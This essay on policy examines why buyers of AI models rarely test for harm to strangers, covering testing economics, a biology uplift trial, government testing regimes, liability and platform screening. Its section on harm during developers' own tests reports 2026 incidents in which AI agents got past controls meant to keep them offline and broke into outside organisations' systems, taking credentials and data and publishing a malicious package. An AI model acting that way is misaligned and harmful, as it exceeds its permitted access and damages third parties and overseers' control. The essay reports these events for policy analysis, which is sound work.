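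The city buying a benefits assistant can apply the same advice on a smaller scale. Before the pilot, it should get in writing the renewal price and the right to take its documents, instructions and records of past answers to another vendor. It should also keep the phone line open until the assistant has passed its tests. After launch, it could put its test questions to one rival product each year, so it knows what to switch to if the assistant fails and the vendor won't fix it.

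## Harms that buyers do not test for

Even a buyer that can freely test a model and refuse it will mostly look for harms that it would have to pay for or be held responsible for. These include most of what could go wrong with a benefits assistant, but very little of what worries people who study frontier models, such as a stranger using the same model to attack a power company.

### Why some harms are not worth a buyer's money

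The value to a buyer of testing for a particular harm is roughly:

*p* × *H* × *a* × *s*

Here *p* is the chance that the test finds a fault, and *H* is the total harm the fault would do. *a* is the share of that harm the buyer would prevent by refusing the model, and *s* is the share of the prevented harm the buyer would otherwise have borne.

Suppose a hospital is considering a model to summarise patients' notes. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a test would reveal dangerous errors in drug doses. If the hospital used the model, those errors would do $5 million of harm to its patients, and the hospital would bear perhaps 40 percent of this, or $2 million, through lawsuits and extra treatment. Refusing the model would prevent all of the harm, so the test is worth $200,000 to the hospital, which is 10 percent of $2 million.

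The hospital could also test whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Suppose the test has a 1 percent chance of finding that it would, and the harm would be $10 billion. If the hospital refuses the model, the vendor can still sell it to everyone else, and anyone planning an attack can open another account. Suppose, generously, that the refusal prevents one ten-thousandth of the harm, and that the hospital would have borne one ten-thousandth of the prevented harm. The test is then worth $1 to the hospital. It would be worth only $10,000 even if the hospital counted everyone's losses as its own, but up to $100 million to a public body that could take the model off the market.

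A buyer can prevent harm to strangers from its own use of a model by refusing the model. But if the hospital's AI agent floods a small supplier with false orders, the supplier bears most of the cost, so the hospital has little financial reason to test for the fault unless the law makes it pay. If the harm happens before the model goes on sale, *a* is zero, because no buyer has had a chance to refuse the model.

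Hospitals do have a stake in preventing one kind of misuse, hacking, because criminals often attack their computers. Still, a hospital that learns a model is good at hacking has a reason to repair its own systems, perhaps with the model's help, but little reason to reject the model.

### Harm during developers' own tests

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI later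 counted four compromised services, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or on how its products worked. A customer running an acceptance test on one of those products that month would have seen no sign of a problem.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. Three organisations were affected:

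- At the first, the models took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- The second was a security company. A model published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to this company, and the model used the credentials it found there to go further.
- At the third, a model broke into an application connected to the internet.

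Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

These organisations were not harmed by buying a model, so testing one before purchase would not have protected them. A customer's test might also have missed the behaviour, because Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it adds to its products. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked what happened.

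The European Commission has powers that buyers lack. Both companies had already voluntarily given documents to its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

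Unnamed people told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, neither the Act nor any buyer's test covers this kind of harm.

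### What a test for misuse requires

To find out whether a model makes large-scale misuse easier, a tester has to compare what people can do with and without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others could use only the internet.

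Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

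An ordinary buyer could not have run this trial, partly because it took so much work. It lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. At $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $450,000.

The trial also needed a laboratory equipped to handle biological hazards, approval from an ethics board, and advisers on biosecurity and national security, who decided whether the results were safe to publish. A large teaching hospital might have all of these, but it would have no reason to use them when deciding whether to buy a tool for summarising notes.

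Buyers would also have trouble running such a test because they usually get the model with its safety filters on. The participants used models without these filters, which normally block dangerous requests. If a filtered model refused a request, that would not show whether someone who got around the filters could still learn something dangerous from it.

Even this trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many in total as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

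The results also go out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. A buyer that waited for such a trial would get results for a model it was no longer considering.

A cheaper test would be to give the model written questions about biology, but Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on such questions and found little benefit in the laboratory. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. These findings are somewhat reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but they don't show what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

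### Who tests for these harms now

Developers do much of this testing themselves and publish some of the results in reports that accompany new models. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, starting with 40 challenges and later adding harder ones. It uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Buyers can read developers' reports, but the developers choose what goes into them.

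CAISI tests models for the US government under voluntary agreements. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings. An ordinary buyer would need this kind of access but can't get it.

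Buyers see little of this work. By November 2026, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The testing process covers only cyber abilities, so it would not measure what the biology trial measured.

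Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention buyers. It also aims to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to cybersecurity tools, including some frontier models, so a hospital might get a model without the test results. The administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

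Buyers are more likely to notice any delay caused by the 30-day review. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn companies in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could hold up their access to new capabilities.

The government also used a stronger power that month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then got approval for a broad launch in early July.

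*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing without published rules or a way to appeal. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government's ban removed the models from every customer at once, which a buyer can't do. But outsiders can't judge whether the government had good reasons for the ban.

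A check on releases also misses what a developer does with models it isn't releasing. On 8 July, the day that news came of the approval for GPT-5.6, agents in OpenAI's tests regained access to the internet. Those agents ran mainly on a model that nobody had proposed to release.

| Who tests | What they look for | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Reports that the developer writes |
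| CAISI | Risks to national security | Very little since it stopped publishing research |
| US agencies under the June order | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Almost nothing, because the process is classified and the framework unpublished |
| The EU's AI Office | Whether developers assess and reduce serious risks | The general topics of its requests |

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Its inquiries may eventually make more information public. In July 2026, NIST also launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform could help buyers compare models' performance, but buyers already test mostly for performance.

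### Governments that buy for the public

A national government bears much more of the harm than a hospital does, because many of the strangers at risk are its own citizens. A government can also award contracts based partly on how a vendor treats everyone else. For example, it could buy only from developers that let outside auditors examine their internal testing, as Brundage and colleagues propose. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nextgov reported that the head of the FedRAMP security programme had told vendors to stay out of government if they are slow to fix security flaws. A vendor that repairs its product to keep federal customers usually repairs it for its other customers too.

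So far, US purchasing rules focus on the government's own use of AI. A test under GSA's contract clause covers the system as configured for government users, so it would reveal little about what another customer could do with the same model and weaker filters.

Events in 2026 also suggest that even a large buyer's refusal has limited reach. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, but Anthropic kept selling Claude and released new models. Export controls, which are a regulator's power rather than a buyer's, took two of those models away from the public. The dispute began because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model, so a government buying on the public's behalf will not necessarily ask for more safety. Buyers could still use purchasing conditions to get information from developers, because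 developers can provide it without giving up any sales.

### Liability and insurance

Buyers would have a reason to test for the harm their systems do to strangers if the law made buyers pay for it. Courts already hold organisations responsible for some of their systems' errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares. But he was a customer of the airline rather than a stranger, and he had a screenshot of the answer.

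A third party harmed by a model may not know whom to sue, or even that anything has happened. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude models entered learned of it only because Anthropic told them. The June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it gives victims no new right to sue.

Liability also does little to make buyers guard against losses larger than they could pay. A $300 million claim would ruin a hospital with $300 million in assets, so the threat of a $10 billion claim gives it hardly any extra reason to be careful.

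Insurance could help with both the size of a loss and the cost of testing. An insurer that covers 500 hospitals could test a model once, then charge hospitals more for using it if the test shows it is risky. But the insurer would need records of past losses to set a fair price, and few exist for severe misuse of frontier models. A single fault could also lead to claims from all 500 hospitals in the same week, the kind of risk insurers try to avoid.

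The case for holding buyers liable is fairly good when their own systems do the harm, but weak when other customers misuse the model, because a court would have no reason to make a hospital pay for what a stranger did through another account. The law could make the developer pay instead, as the EU's fines might. That would encourage developers to test before sale, which is a different solution from relying on buyers.

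### Platforms that screen models for many customers

Cloud platforms and other intermediaries might do better than individual buyers, because they can reject a model for many customers at once and spread the cost of testing across them. GSA's USAi platform works this way for federal agencies. It launched without Grok, but the reason is disputed, so the omission is not a clear example of screening.

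Commercial platforms have mixed incentives. The July break-in gave them a reason to take dangerous abilities seriously, since it affected Hugging Face and a customer of Modal. But platforms earn money from the models they offer, and some also have a stake in the developer. Amazon and Google both sell Claude through their clouds and have invested in Anthropic. Some smaller resellers don't even supply the right product. Fang and colleagues checked 28 models from six resellers and found that seven of the models did not match the official service.

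A customer that a platform turns away can often go straight to the developer. Screening would work best if the major platforms and the developers' own services applied similar standards, but competition gives each of them a reason to be slightly less strict than the rest. Even then, screening would cover only models offered to customers. No platform could have screened the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered it for sale.
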